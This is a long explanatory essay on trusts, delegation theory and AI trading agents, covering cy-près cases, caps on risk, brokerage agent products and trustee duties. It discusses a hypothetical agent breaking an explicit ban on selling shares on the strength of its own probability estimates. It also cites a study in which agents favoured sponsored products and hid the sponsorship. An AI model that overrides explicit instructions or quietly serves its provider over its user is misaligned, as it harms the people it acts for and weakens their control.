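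By 2002 the foundation was short of money. Goldman, in *Just What the Doctor Ordered?*, attributes this to decades of expensive lawsuits and to Barnes's restrictions on the foundation's investments. Three Philadelphia foundations had promised to help raise $150 million if the gallery moved to the city, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Judge backs move by Barnes Gallery* (2004).

In January 2004, Judge Stanley Ott allowed the foundation to enlarge its board, but he was not yet convinced that it needed to move. He told it to find out whether it could raise $50 million or more by selling land and art that did not hang in the gallery. In December he concluded that such sales would raise only $20 million, as the Los Angeles Times (2004) reported. He therefore considered moving the "least drastic modification" that would save the foundation. The new building would recreate the old galleries.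 A group of students opposed the move and argued that selling assets and raising admission prices would have been enough.

The Barnes and Buck rulings are fairly easy to reconcile. Having too little money can prevent a charity from doing what its founder asked, but having too much usually can't. Mrs Buck's trustee also wanted to change where the benefit went, while the Barnes trustees said they would keep teaching art, but in a different place. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *The Real Meaning of a Court Battle* defends Ott on the ground that the foundation's mission was never in question.

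Barnes might not have accepted that the place was only a means. He spent much of his life fighting Philadelphia's cultural elite and almost never lent them a painting. Goldman suggests that he might have sold a few Renoirs instead. The outcome in a case like this depends largely on whether the judge treats a term as part of the purpose or as a way of achieving it, and the founder may never have drawn that distinction.

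### Following the words

People often defend strict enforcement by saying that donors will give less if courts rewrite their terms. Dale knew of no data on this. He suggested checking whether gifts fell in Britain after it widened cy-près in 1960.

A better argument for holding managers to the settlor's terms is that a manager who knows a good enough reason will free him from those terms has a motive to look for one, and the settlor isn't there to contradict him. Members of the San Francisco Foundation discussed spending Mrs Buck's money outside Marin in November 1979, a month before the court's preliminary order setting up the trust, while in public they went on promising to carry out her will. The Barnes Foundation had sworn that it would never try to move the gallery, and Ott reminded it of this when he allowed the move. In 2023 a court also let it lend paintings and temporarily rearrange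 them (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023). Each of these requests may still have been reasonable.

### Following the purpose

Literal obedience can also destroy what the settlor wanted to protect. Foley quotes an earlier New York opinion that a trustee with no power of sale would otherwise have to "stand idly by until the trust fund has entirely disappeared". He also cites a Kentucky case in which a man had directed his trustees to continue his business. Prohibition then made it unprofitable, and the court let them sell.

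This approach is weak because the court has to guess what a dead person would have wanted. Goldman would like the Barnes gallery nearer his own apartment, but says his wishes are irrelevant. He says the only question is "What would Barnes do?" and that nobody can know the answer. A judge who has to guess will probably imagine what a sensible person would want, which works badly for settlors with unusual aims. Foley, for example, treated a publisher devoted to his newspaper as a father concerned about his children's income.

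### Putting the living beneficiaries first

Langbein starts with an example from the legal scholar Gareth Jones. A man may burn his own Rembrandt, but he cannot leave it in trust and order the trustees to burn it. While he is alive, he can change his mind and has to face his family, and neither is true after his death. The painting also no longer belongs to him, because the trustees hold the legal title and the beneficiaries have an ownership interest that courts will enforce. Section 404 of the code requires a private trust to be for the benefit of its beneficiaries, and a settlor cannot waive this.

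Langbein applies the same rule to investments. He imagines a man who worked for IBM for 35 years, leaves his family a trust that holds only IBM shares, and forbids the trustee to sell them because "You just cannot do better". About 70% of the risk of owning a share comes from the particular company or from its industry and similar groupings. An investor can remove most of that risk almost for free by diversifying, so the family earns no extra return for bearing it. Langbein therefore thinks courts should refuse to enforce the ban.

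In *Empty Promises*, Cooper agrees that the ban should go, but would treat it as a mistake. He is more worried about settlors who know what they are doing, such as a founder who admits that his family would make more money by selling the business, but wants them to keep it because it honours the family name and will still give them enough to live on. Under an objective test of benefit, a court might let the trustee sell anyway. Cooper predicts that such founders would avoid the rule by choosing other states' laws or using companies instead of trusts, so the rule would not help their beneficiaries.

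In reply, Langbein says the limit is old and narrow. Courts follow the settlor's directions unless someone proves that doing so harms the beneficiaries, and a person who dislikes the limit can make a gift without a trust. A reviewer for Jotwell, a site where legal scholars recommend one another's work, agrees that the rule is not much of an innovation.

Correction would solve the IBM case without a rule that overrides the settlor's wishes. The founder who wants to honour the family name is the harder case, because he has made no mistake. If his heirs also care about the name, they can keep the business without being ordered to. If they don't, the main benefit goes to the founder, who is no longer alive to enjoy it. This favours Langbein's argument, though the same reasoning would also defeat many promises that people care about making and keeping. The argument does not extend easily to charities,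 where usually no particular people own the benefit.

### Who may release the manager

Foley wrote that the Pulitzer trustees faced a crisis "where there is no self-help available to them". He decided whether they had the power to sell, but left the price and the buyer to them and the other directors. If courts settled those matters too, he warned, people in the trustees' position would use judges to escape responsibility for their own decisions.

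Someone other than a judge can release the manager. The San Francisco Foundation's rules let its committee change the purpose of a gift, but only by a unanimous vote. In January 1984 four members voted to spend some of the Buck money elsewhere, two voted against and one abstained, so the foundation went to court. Under the version of section 412 in PocketLaw's *UTC 412*, a trustee who is not a beneficiary can end a trust without going to court if circumstances have changed unexpectedly, the trust's main purposes allow it and all the qualified beneficiaries consent.

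Sometimes a trustee acts before getting a court's approval. In one of the cases Foley relied on, a trustee sold risky securities years before the will allowed it. The trustee risked having the courts reject the sale, but they upheld it.

Having to ask permission is a weak safeguard if nobody argues against the request. Goldman describes a bias in favour of change, because the trustees make the request and appear to speak for the settlor. In a charity case, the state's attorney general is often the only official who can oppose them. Ott complained that the attorney general's office "merely sat as second chair" to the Barnes Foundation's lawyers, so he had to raise questions about the finances himself. He later held that the Friends of the Barnes Foundation had no standing to oppose the move, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Barnes gets go-ahead to move art* (2008). In the Buck case, the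 attorney general, the county and the other trustees all opposed the change, and it failed. Their opposition may well have made the difference, although two cases can't prove that it did.

### When an AI agent has nobody to ask

Ott took more than two years to approve the Barnes move, and the Buck case lasted two and a half years. An AI agent that trades shares may have only minutes to resolve a similar conflict.

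Suppose the grandfather has died and left $5 million of shares in his company to the family's fund, with the instruction "Never sell these shares". On Sunday night the company announces that it may default on a loan. The agent expects the price to fall throughout Monday morning, and nobody in the family answers its messages.

Let *q* be the probability that the family or a court would permit the sale if there were time to ask. Let *L* be the expected loss from waiting, and *C* the cost of making a sale that they would have refused. Selling at once has the higher expected value if

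*q* > *C* / ( *L* + *C* )

If waiting would cost $1 million and an unwanted sale would do $200,000 of harm, the agent should sell whenever *q* is above 17%. On this reasoning, it would break an explicit ban even if it thought the ban was 75% likely to stand.

The agent supplies all of these numbers itself, as the Barnes trustees did, but it has no judge to question them. If it tends to exaggerate emergencies, it will often break bans. Anyone who learns that it sells in an emergency can also forge an announcement and buy the shares cheaply. The agent could demand much stronger evidence before departing from an instruction, as courts do before correcting a mistake, but it would still be judging that evidence alone.

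A second AI system could review the decision within seconds. This would help if the reviewer looked for its own evidence and argued for keeping the shares. If it ran on the same model and read only the first agent's report, it would probably repeat the first agent's errors.

Without selling, the agent can still confirm the announcement with the company, stop buying more of the shares, find cash elsewhere for the family's bills and keep trying to wake someone. If its mandate allows options and they are available on this company, it could buy puts that limit the loss for a week. The premium might be high on such a night, but the family would still own the shares on Monday evening and could decide for itself.

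If only a sale would help, the decision depends largely on whether the agent can undo it. The agent can usually buy back listed shares, at some cost in tax and fees. It can't recover a family home after someone else has moved in, and Pulitzer's sons could not easily have restored the *World* once the buyer had merged it with another paper. If the sale is irreversible and explicitly banned, the agent should wait, even though waiting will sometimes cost the family a lot of money.

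The grandfather could have reduced that cost by naming someone who can answer within an hour and saying what the agent should do if nobody does. Dale jokes that Mrs Buck might have added "I really mean it!" to her will, but Pulitzer had more or less done that, and Foley still let his sons sell. Knowing the grandfather's reason would help the agent more than such emphasis. The threatened default undermines his reason if he wrote "Never sell these shares, because they are the safest thing we own", but not if he wrote "because our name is on the factory".

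## Limiting what the manager may do

The grandfather's ban on selling his shares ruled out one act and left other decisions to the manager. A family can use such limits instead of rewarding results, or alongside a reward. It might require the manager to keep at least $1 million in cash, or to get a signature for any payment above $50,000. The family can check whether the manager obeyed just by looking at what he did, without working out whether a good year came from skill or luck.

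Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), describes how his research moved from pay for performance to the many non-financial instruments that firms also use. In the 1970s, he had also developed what became economists' standard model of limits on what an agent may do.

### A cap on risky assets

In this model the principal can't make payments depend on what happens, so she chooses only which decisions to allow. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) derives the best set of permitted decisions under fairly general conditions. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) gives the formula from which the simplest case follows.

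Suppose the only decision is what share of the fund to put in risky assets. The right share for the family, θ, depends on market conditions that the manager can see and the family can't. All the family knows is that θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The manager always wants θ + *b*, perhaps because risk raises his bonus. If he chooses the share *y*, the family's loss is

( *y* − θ )²

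The best rule lets the manager choose any share up to a cap of 1 − *b*. If *b* is 0.2, the cap is 0.8, and he reaches it whenever θ is above 0.6. In those cases the right share lies between 0.6 and 1, so it averages 0.8, the same as the cap. A lower or higher cap would no longer match the average right share in the cases it affected.

When θ is below 0.6, the manager overshoots by 0.2 and the loss is 0.04. When θ is above 0.6, the loss averages about 0.013. The expected loss is therefore 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.013, or about 0.029. With full freedom it would be 0.04, and if the family fixed the share at one half it would be 0.083. Taking square roots, these correspond to typical errors of 17, 20 and 29 percentage points. (The figure for full freedom assumes that the manager can borrow to hold more than 100% in risky assets. If he can't, the loss is about 0.035.)

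| Manager's bias *b* | Best cap | Loss with the cap | Loss with full freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.010 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.029 | 0.040 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.054 | 0.090 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.075 | 0.160 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.250 |

A manager with a small bias hardly needs a cap. With a bias of 0.3, letting the manager choose any share is worse than fixing the share at one half, but setting a cap is better than either. With a bias of 0.5, the manager would always choose the largest share the cap allows, so the family might as well set the share itself.

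The cap does not correct the manager's bias below 0.8. With *b* at 0.2, he always obeys the cap but still takes 20 percentage points more risk than the family would want in 60% of cases.

### When a simple cap is not the best rule

The best rule depends on how θ is distributed. *Random Cap* (Jia, 2026) gives an example in which the right share is either 40% or 90%, with equal chances, and the manager always wants ten percentage points more. The family gets the right share every time if it lets him choose only between 40% and 90%. When he wants 50%, he settles for 40% because 90% is much further away, and when he wants 100%, he takes 90%. No cap can do this, because any cap that allows 90% also allows 50%.

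*Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2009) finds that ruling out compromises is often useful when θ can take only a few values. The paper compares this to a judge telling jurors not to convict on a lesser charge just because they are unsure about murder.

A family would have to know a great deal about markets to offer the right menu. Jia also considers a principal who knows only the average of the manager's preferred decisions and wants the best guarantee against the worst possible distribution. This principal should draw the cap by lottery and tell the manager the result before he chooses. Any fixed cap does especially badly under some distribution, and the lottery protects her against that. But Jia acknowledges that literal lotteries over legal limits are uncommon, and a family with one fund would probably find it strange to set its investment policy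 at random.

A plain cap is still a sensible default. *Relational delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2007) shows that an upper limit is best under any smooth distribution when the bias is small. The family may also not know how biased its manager is. *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias* finds that the principal should give every manager the same cap if her utility is concave enough, roughly meaning that each further step from her ideal hurts her more than the last.

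When a family delegates two decisions to a manager, linking them can help. Suppose he wants to put more into both shares and property than the family would like. According to *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022), the best rule in some cases is to fix the total for the two and let him divide it. If he is equally biased towards both, his bias no longer affects the split, and the family still benefits from what he knows about each market.

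Limits can also make a manager lazy. Research takes effort, and he has little reason to do it if he can't act on what he learns. Ball and Gao find that when the bias is small, the best rule has a gap around the decision he would make without any research. With *b* at 0.2, a manager who had done no research would want 70% in risky assets. The family might forbid anything between 60% and 80% and set the cap a little above 80%, so that he can't stay ignorant and still get the 70% he wants. Ball and Gao also find conditions under which a principal does better with a slightly biased manager than with an unbiased one. Punishing an unbiased manager for his ignorance hurts the principal as much as it hurts him, because they want the same thing.

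### Combining limits with pay

Paying the manager a share of his excess return should encourage research, but he can undo the incentive if he is free to trade as he likes. If he gets 10% of the excess return and takes positions that could gain or lose $2 million against the benchmark, he stands to gain or lose $200,000. If the family doubles his share to 20%, he can halve his positions and still have only $200,000 at stake.

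Dybvig, Farnsworth and Carpenter (2004), in *Portfolio Performance and Agency*, argue that this is why earlier models found such bonuses useless for encouraging effort. In their own model, the contract also restricts the portfolio. The manager studies the market and reports what he has learned, and the contract specifies which portfolio he must hold for each report.

If the family can't see how hard he works but can check that he uses his information as agreed, the best fee is

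*B* × [ *R*_P + *k*( *R*_P − *R*_B ) ]

where *R*_P is what a dollar in the fund has become, *R*_B is what a dollar in the benchmark has become, and *B* and *k* are constants. With *B* at $100,000 and *k* at 4, the manager earns $126,000 if the fund returns 10% and the benchmark 6%. If the fund returns only 2%, he earns $86,000. The bonus gives him a reason to work, and the limits stop him from shrinking his positions to escape it.

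If the family can't check how the manager uses his information either, he has a reason to claim he has learned very little and to stay close to the benchmark, where his pay is safer. Investors call such managers closet indexers, because they charge for active management while copying an index. In the model, the family counters this by paying him extra for bolder positions.

Few real contracts do that, and most real limits restrain risk instead of encouraging it. Dybvig and colleagues suggest one possible explanation, that managers already have reasons outside the contract to take too much risk, such as the new money that follows a good year. They say they don't know which explanation is right. Their model assumes that the family knows how able the manager is, so it doesn't help the family tell a skilled manager from one who sells crash insurance.

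### Taking more risk inside the limits

According to Dybvig and colleagues, common limits specify which assets the manager may hold, how much he may put in each class, what credit ratings his bonds must have and how much he may invest in one company or industry. Most of these limits apply to categories, and risk varies a great deal within a category.

A manager who wants 120% of the fund in shares can get around the 80% cap by filling the 80% with companies whose prices swing 1.5 times as much as the market. Since 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2, the fund then rises and falls with the market as much as he wanted. If he does this whenever the cap would limit him, the family's expected loss returns to 0.04, the same as with no cap, and the fund also bears the risks specific to those companies.

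Other limits have similar gaps. A manager restricted to highly rated bonds can buy the ones that pay the most interest for their rating, which are usually the ones other investors trust least. A rule against putting more than a tenth of the fund in one company still allows the manager to split it among ten companies that all depend on the price of oil. Lo's second imaginary fund would have complied with a ban on options because it held only shares, but it still carried the risk of an option seller.

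The family could instead limit the fund's measured risk, for example how far its returns may stray from the benchmark's. Investors increasingly do this. Unlike the 80% cap, such a limit treats shares with large swings as riskier. But these measures usually rely on past prices, so they can miss the same hidden losses that the Sharpe ratio misses.

A limit on the amount at stake is much harder to evade, as long as the manager can't borrow or sell options. But a manager trusted with only $200,000 can't manage the other $9.8 million.

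### Trusting an AI agent with one task

With an AI agent, the family may not know the size of the bias or even its direction. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) ask when it is still rational to delegate to such an agent. They weigh its accuracy, how closely its values match the principal's, and its reach, meaning the options and situations open to it.

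Handing over every possible decision requires almost perfect agreement. If the family and the agent rank any two acts differently, the agent will choose the one the family likes less when those are the only two options. Herrmann and colleagues prove that a principal who is willing to delegate every decision must expect to share the agent's preferences once she learns what it believes and wants. Even if their values are identical, she has to trust its beliefs completely. For example, if she learns that the agent expects an investment to return at least 5%, she must then expect at least 5% herself.

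Delegating a single kind of decision requires much less of the agent. In one example, a woman will be offered a bet that pays $1 if it rains, at a price she doesn't know yet. She thinks the chance of rain is 50%. Her agent is far too cautious, putting the chance at 60% when rain is certain and at 40% when rain is impossible. If the bet costs 50 cents, the agent takes it only when it will win. The agent declines the bet at 90 cents and accepts it at 30 cents, as she would have done. She therefore does at least as well by delegating as by deciding herself. Yet if she knew that the agent's forecast was 60%, she could infer that rain was certain and would want the 90-cent bet, which the agent would refuse.

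Better information doesn't always make up for different values, even on one task. Suppose a box contains −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely, and Alice can open it and take what is inside or leave it shut. If she always opens it, she gets 2 on average. Bob knows one of the three values that is *not* in the box. If he shared her values, he would earn her about 2.33. But half the time he acts as if every payoff were 4 higher than it is for her, and half the time as if it were 3 lower. He then earns her about 1.92, so she should decide for herself. (Herrmann and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a different score, despite an adding mistake in Bob's total.)

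Access to more options can instead favor hiring the manager. In another example, Alice has access to three boxes, and Bob has access to the same three plus two better ones. They think alike and want the same things, but he averages 1.9 per box and she averages about 0.67. Even if he charged her a fee of 1 per box, she would gain by hiring him. His wider access would count against him if the extra boxes were worse.

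A family that isn't sure of an AI agent's values has a reason to limit what the agent can do. Suppose the agent can only move cash among three insured accounts in the family's name to get the best interest rate. The agent could do this well even if it were indifferent to the family's security, and a bad choice would cost only a little interest. If it could also borrow, sell the house and write to the family's bank, the family would need to know far more about it.

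Herrmann and colleagues assume an agent that consistently maximizes expected utility, and they concede that this rarely holds for systems built on neural networks. Their test also requires the family to predict which decisions the agent will face. This is fairly easy if the agent manages three bank accounts, but very hard if it is told to "manage our affairs". For small tasks that recur often, the family can try the agent and compare its results with their own. Herrmann and colleagues warn that trial and error becomes less useful as the stakes rise, because a family can't learn much from a mistake that loses everything it has.

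### Limits in AI trading products

Several American trading platforms began letting AI agents trade for ordinary customers in 2026. The broker Robinhood (2026) launched its version on 27 May. Customers connect an agent from another company and put money into a separate account for that agent.

The separate account limits what the agent can trade with but not what it can see. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, a connected agent can read the balances, positions, order history and account numbers of all the customer's Robinhood accounts. Once the agent's provider has this information, the provider's terms govern it instead of Robinhood's. According to Robinhood's *Trading with your agent*, agents could at first place only "long equities orders", so they could not trade options or bet on falling prices. Robinhood promises on the same page to support more assets soon, and each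 addition will make it harder to say how much the agent can lose.

Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* advertises that customers approve each trade by default, but an agent can trade without confirmation if the customer has told it to act without asking. By contrast, Robinhood's agreement for Cortex, its in-app assistant, allows no transaction until the customer has reviewed and confirmed the order. InvestmentNews' *Robinhood just made a bold move into AI-powered trading* reports that customers can disconnect an agent with one tap, and that support staff can compare an instruction with what the agent did. This comparison may show why a customer lost money, but it doesn't recover the money.

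The comparison site Finder reviewed the disclosures of five platforms in an article that Boston 25 News published. The limits vary widely.

| Platform | Main limits on the agent |
|---|---|
| Robinhood | Separate account that the customer funds; a notification for each trade |
| Coinbase | Separate sub-account; customer sets limits on capital, permitted assets and the size of trades |
| Public | Customer approves each agent before it starts |
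| SoFi, with Composer | Customer sets the trading rules in advance and can test them on past data |
| Webull | Agent connects to the main account; the disclosures describe no separate one |

Finder found that all five leave the risk of the agent's investment decisions with the customer. Under its terms, Robinhood does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the agents, takes no responsibility for losses from their decisions, and expects customers to make sure the agents work as intended. Customers also assume the risk of whatever the agent's provider does with their data. In the agreement for testing its own agent, Robinhood assigns all gains and losses to customers and advises them not to deposit more than they are prepared to lose.

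The usual insurance, from the non-profit Securities Investor Protection Corporation, replaces up to $500,000 of a customer's missing assets when a broker fails. It doesn't cover a fall in a share's price or a trade the customer never intended.

Although a broker can reasonably object to paying for the mistakes of software it neither built nor chose, it designs the account, and it has less reason to build in good limits if its customers bear every loss. LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026) argues that such terms don't settle the harder regulatory questions. For now, apart from any legal duties the agent's provider may owe, the customer's best protection is to set tight limits herself.

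A family that puts $100,000 of its $10 million into a separate account for the agent can lose at most 1% of its fund there, as long as the agent can't borrow and nobody refills the account after a loss. A cap on the size of each trade is a weaker protection, because the agent can split a large order into many small ones unless there is also a daily limit. Approvals, like signed mandates, protect customers only if they read what they are agreeing to.

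Even a crude cap can prevent losses that a careful instruction can't. In February 2026 an AI trading bot called Lobstar Wilde, which wasn't connected to any of the five platforms, tried to send a stranger a small tip in cryptocurrency. It sent its entire holdings, which it said were worth about a quarter of a million dollars. Its instructions had included "make no mistakes". A $100 limit on transfers, enforced by software the bot couldn't change, would have prevented almost all of the loss.

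### Banks that block AI agents

Sometimes a bank sets the limit, rather than the family or its manager. Citigroup and Bank of America have restricted AI agents' access to their clients' accounts, according to a Financial Times report summarized in The Daily Upside's *Why Some Banks Are Blocking AI Access*. These agents include Meta's Muse, an assistant that can track budgets and manage spending.

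Financial technology vendors told The Daily Upside that banks might do this because an attacker could take over an agent, or the agent could leak the client's data. Danny Lohrfink, a co-founder of Wealth.com, added that "There's really no undo button on a wire transfer." The difficulty of reversing a transfer is a good reason to require a person's approval, but a weaker reason to keep out an agent that only reads balances. Such an agent could still leak data.

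Lohrfink also mentioned a reason unrelated to safety. Banks make money by lending out cash that customers leave in accounts paying little interest. Most customers would move it if they could tell an agent to find the best rate. Suppose the family keeps $1 million in an account that pays 0.5% when another bank offers 4%. An agent that moved the money would earn the family an extra $35,000 a year, and the family's bank would lose a cheap source of funds.

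These explanations come from outsiders, so they don't show why Citigroup and Bank of America acted. Both motives could be real, and a complete block serves both. A bank that cared only about safety could let an agent propose a transfer, then ask the client to confirm it in the bank's own app. The family would then get most of the protection and could still earn the better rate.

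## Duties of loyalty and prudence, judged afterwards

Limits work only for acts the family thought of in advance. For everything else, the family can require the manager to be loyal and careful, and let a court decide later whether he was. Trustees normally owe both duties even if the person who set up the trust never mentioned them.

The duty of loyalty requires a trustee to act in the beneficiaries' interest instead of his own. The duty of prudence requires the care, skill and caution that the trust's purpose calls for, and courts expect more of professionals than of amateurs. Neither duty sets a numerical standard. A judge decides afterwards whether the trustee's conduct was acceptable at the time, given what he knew or should have found out.

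### Why an open duty is hard to game

A manager with a value target knows what counts as success, so he can look for the easiest way to reach it. Under an open duty, he has no figure to aim at. If he stakes the family's $14 million on a 70% chance of reaching $20 million, a judge can ask why he took a 30% chance of ruin with money meant for security. The judge can ask similar questions about inflated closing prices, or about a trick nobody has invented yet, even if the mandate doesn't mention them.

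A lawsuit also brings out evidence that the family never saw. A manager who looked skilled because he sold crash insurance has to produce his trading records, which will show the options he sold. Liability for imprudence is also fairer to skilled managers than a deposit they forfeit after any crash, because a careful but unlucky manager should owe nothing.

But the family will normally sue only after a loss. If the bet pays off, the family has $20 million and no loss to recover, even if the manager was reckless. If the bet fails, he can't repay $14 million unless he is very rich. The threat of a lawsuit is a better deterrent for a bank, which can pay and expects to stay in business.

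### The Kodak shares in the Janes estate

The defendant in *Estate of Janes, Matter of* (1997), a New York Court of Appeals case, was a bank. Rodney Janes, a businessman and former state senator, died in May 1973 and left an estate of $3.5 million. It included $2.5 million in shares, about 71% of which was in Eastman Kodak. Most of the estate was to go into three trusts, which would support charities and give his wife Cynthia, then 72, an income for life. The bank was the trustee and was co-executor with Mrs Janes.

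On 9 August 1973 a bank officer recommended selling some assets to pay the estate's bills, including 800 of its 13,232 Kodak shares, and keeping the rest until the trusts received their money. The officer's memorandum contained no strategy for supporting the widow, Mrs Janes, who had a high-school education and had never had a job. In September two officers met her, and she agreed to sell about 1,200 more shares. They told her the bank would keep the others but discussed nothing that would have helped her judge that decision, and the bank never raised the subject with her again.

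Kodak shares traded at about $139 on the day of that meeting. They fell to $109 by the end of 1973, $63 a year later and $40 by March 1978. When the bank filed its first accounts in February 1980, the estate still held 11,320 shares, worth about $47 each.

Mrs Janes objected to the accounts in 1982, and the state's attorney general later objected on behalf of the charities. The bank replied that a lack of diversification was not imprudent by itself. It argued that the objectors also had to show a weakness in the company, such as poor management or an unreliable record of profits and dividends, and that Kodak was a leading company that many mutual funds owned. The trial judge found that the bank should have sold most of the Kodak shares by 9 August 1973. Both higher courts agreed, and the Court of Appeals refused to judge prudence by a checklist of the company's qualities.

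The trial court's decision, *In re the Estate of Janes*, records that the bank also complained of hindsight, arguing that the objectors had merely noticed afterwards that the estate had lost value. This complaint has some force against the date the judge chose, which was only about five weeks after the bank's appointment, when the shares were near their highest price in the case. A bank that sold the shares gradually over the autumn might have been just as careful. But nobody needed to foresee Kodak's fall to recognize the danger of keeping so much of a widow's support in one company. The appeal judges also blamed the bank for its inattention and for what it failed to tell her, and neither criticism depended on the share price.

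### Two ways to measure the loss

The trial judge ordered the bank to pay $6,080,269, an estimate of what the estate would have gained if the bank had sold the Kodak shares on time and invested the money sensibly. He started with the shares' value on 9 August 1973, which was $1,687,647. He multiplied this by the cumulative return since then on a diversified share fund that the bank managed, and subtracted the dividends and sale proceeds the estate had received from the shares (New York Appellate Division, 1996).

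The Appellate Division replaced this with the value of the capital lost, and the Court of Appeals agreed. Under this rule, the court takes the value of the shares on the day the trustee should have sold them and subtracts what he eventually received or, if the estate still holds the shares, their value at the time of the accounting. The award fell to $4,065,029. This was still more than twice what the shares were worth in 1973, because New York courts can add interest and more than twenty years had passed.

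Suppose the family's manager carelessly keeps $5 million in the grandfather's company and the shares fall to $2 million. The New York rule makes him liable for $3 million before interest. But his mistake cost the family only $2 million if a diversified fund would have fallen to $4 million over the same period, and $6 million if the fund would have grown to $8 million. The trial judge's method would give the right figure in both cases, but only if the court can tell what a careful manager would have bought instead.

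Even the simpler rule is hard to apply. Benjamin, Smith and Kazazian (2005), in *Calculating Damages Over Mismanaged Assets*, call the calculation "very difficult" despite the neat formula. The result can depend heavily on the date the judge chooses. If the judge had chosen the end of 1974, when Kodak was at $63, the loss per share by February 1980 would have been $16 instead of about $90.

### The costs of waiting for a judge

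Mrs Janes died in 1986, eleven years before the final decision. Other disputes have lasted even longer. The New York courts recently rejected an argument that a trustee should have sold at least 90% of a shareholding by April 1972, more than fifty years before their ruling. They rejected it because a previous judgment had already settled the matter.

A trustee who can't predict the verdict has a reason to avoid anything unusual. Suppose an unfamiliar investment has a 60% chance of earning the family $1 million and a 40% chance of losing $500,000. The family gains $400,000 on average. If a court would hold the trustee liable for half of such losses, he pays $100,000 on average and receives none of the gain. He will probably decline, even if the family would have accepted the risk. Performance fees create the opposite problem, because they give a manager a share of the gains but not of the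 losses.

More specific rules reduce the uncertainty. New York's present statute, quoted in the New York Appellate Digest, requires a trustee to diversify unless he reasonably decides that not diversifying is in the beneficiaries' interest. A trustee in the bank's position today would at least know he needed a reason to keep the shares.

Good records also protect trustees. In *Stark v. United States Trust Co. of NY* (1978), a federal court cleared a trustee after a five-day trial in which it found the trustee's employees credible. *Questioning the Trust Law Duty of Loyalty* (Langbein, 2005) cites the case to show how far courts defer to trustees' records. But this deference lets a manager game an open duty by writing careful memoranda to justify what he already wanted to do.

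### Whether a trustee must avoid every conflict

Courts weigh a trustee's reasons when they judge his prudence. Traditional trust law is much stricter about loyalty and requires him to act solely in the beneficiaries' interest. If he buys a painting from the trust, the beneficiaries can undo the sale even if he acted honestly and paid a fair price. Lawyers call this the "no further inquiry" rule, because the court doesn't examine whether the deal was fair. If he has already resold the painting, he may have to hand over his profit.

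Langbein traces the rule's severity to the English Court of Chancery, which had settled it by the early nineteenth century. Chancery was very bad at establishing facts. Lawyers had to write their questions in advance and could not cross-examine witnesses. Until 1813 the Lord Chancellor was the court's only judge, and he had many other jobs. If a court can't detect fraud, it makes sense to forbid every deal that might conceal it.

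Courts can now question witnesses and demand documents, and trustees have to keep records and tell beneficiaries much more than they once did. Langbein therefore proposes that courts still presume that a deal is invalid if the trustee had a conflict of interest, but let the trustee prove that he made it prudently and in the beneficiaries' best interest.

His examples show how the strict rule can punish trustees for helping:

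- The executors of one New York estate had an offer for a property, but one of them, Ely, hoped that the retailer Woolworth would pay more. The others agreed to wait if Ely promised to buy it himself at the price already offered should both buyers drop out. Both did, and he had to buy it. Years later, in 1946, a court let some beneficiaries undo the sale, although the judge considered the price fair and had no doubt about Ely's motives.
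- In Illinois, a tenant farmer became trustee of the land he rented when its owner died, 15 days before the planting season. He renewed his own lease for a year because good tenants were hard to find at short notice. The court gave the trust his profit from the crop, although the trust had lost nothing.
- In *Boardman v. Phipps* (1967), advisers to an English trust worked out how to reorganize a company it partly owned. The trust declined to buy the extra shares the plan needed, so they bought them with their own money. Everyone gained, but the House of Lords made them give the trust their profit on those shares.

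Defenders of the strict rule say that it deters trustees whose disloyalty would be hard to prove. Handing back profits is a weak punishment by itself. If a disloyal deal earns a trustee $100,000 and the beneficiaries catch him one time in five, he keeps $80,000 on average. A rule that makes cases easier to win raises his chance of losing. Langbein accepts that the danger of disloyalty can be serious, for example when an executor who wants to buy a farm has no reason to look for rival bidders, but he thinks a presumption against the executor is enough.

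Some areas of law have already moved toward his position. *Sole Interest or Best Interest*, a JD Supra commentary whose author dislikes the trend, quotes a model law on powers of attorney under which an agent who acts carefully for the principal's best interest isn't liable solely because the agent also benefits. Company law once applied the strict rule to directors but now regulates their conflicts of interest instead of banning them.

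A trustee who has time can also ask a court for permission first, and the court will consider whether the deal benefits the beneficiaries. Langbein suggests that a trustee who could have asked but didn't should pay the beneficiaries' legal costs if they challenge him. This seems a good compromise for human trustees because it preserves deals like Ely's and gives trustees a reason to disclose them in advance.

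### Contract terms that nobody wrote

Both duties add terms that the family never wrote into the mandate. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that such additions make incomplete contracts between people workable, with courts, customs and shared ideas of decent behaviour filling the gaps. Without this support, the robot knocks over the vase that the worker walks around. They conclude that researchers need to build AI systems that can connect an incomplete instruction to the norms around it.

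A language model can usually explain the rule on whether a trustee may buy a painting from the trust. But unlike a human worker, the model has no money or reputation to lose by breaking the rule, so knowing the rule doesn't give it the same reason to obey.

Riedl and Desai describe the duty of loyalty as a substitute for listing everything an agent mustn't do. If a principal gives an agent $10,000 to buy 100 widgets and the agent finds them for $9,000, the agent can't charge the full $10,000 and keep the difference, even if nobody forbade it.

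An AI agent can fail its user in a similar way to benefit its provider. Suppose a customer asks for an item under $500, and the agent finds it at $425 and $450. It picks the $450 offer because the provider has a deal with that seller. The agent has done what the customer asked and may not have said anything false. Riedl and Desai point out that the usual aims of AI training, helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, don't clearly rule this out. They want developers to add loyalty to the user.

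This worry is realistic. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, cites a 2026 study of 23 language models that faced such conflicts of interest. Most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents, and some concealed the sponsorship.

### What agency law offers

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) describes a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. This is a more extreme version of the family's instruction. The law of agency, which governs people who act for others, helps identify what the user and the agent's provider need to know: which methods the instruction allows, when the agent must report or ask for consent, whether it may pass work to other agents, and who pays if it causes harm.

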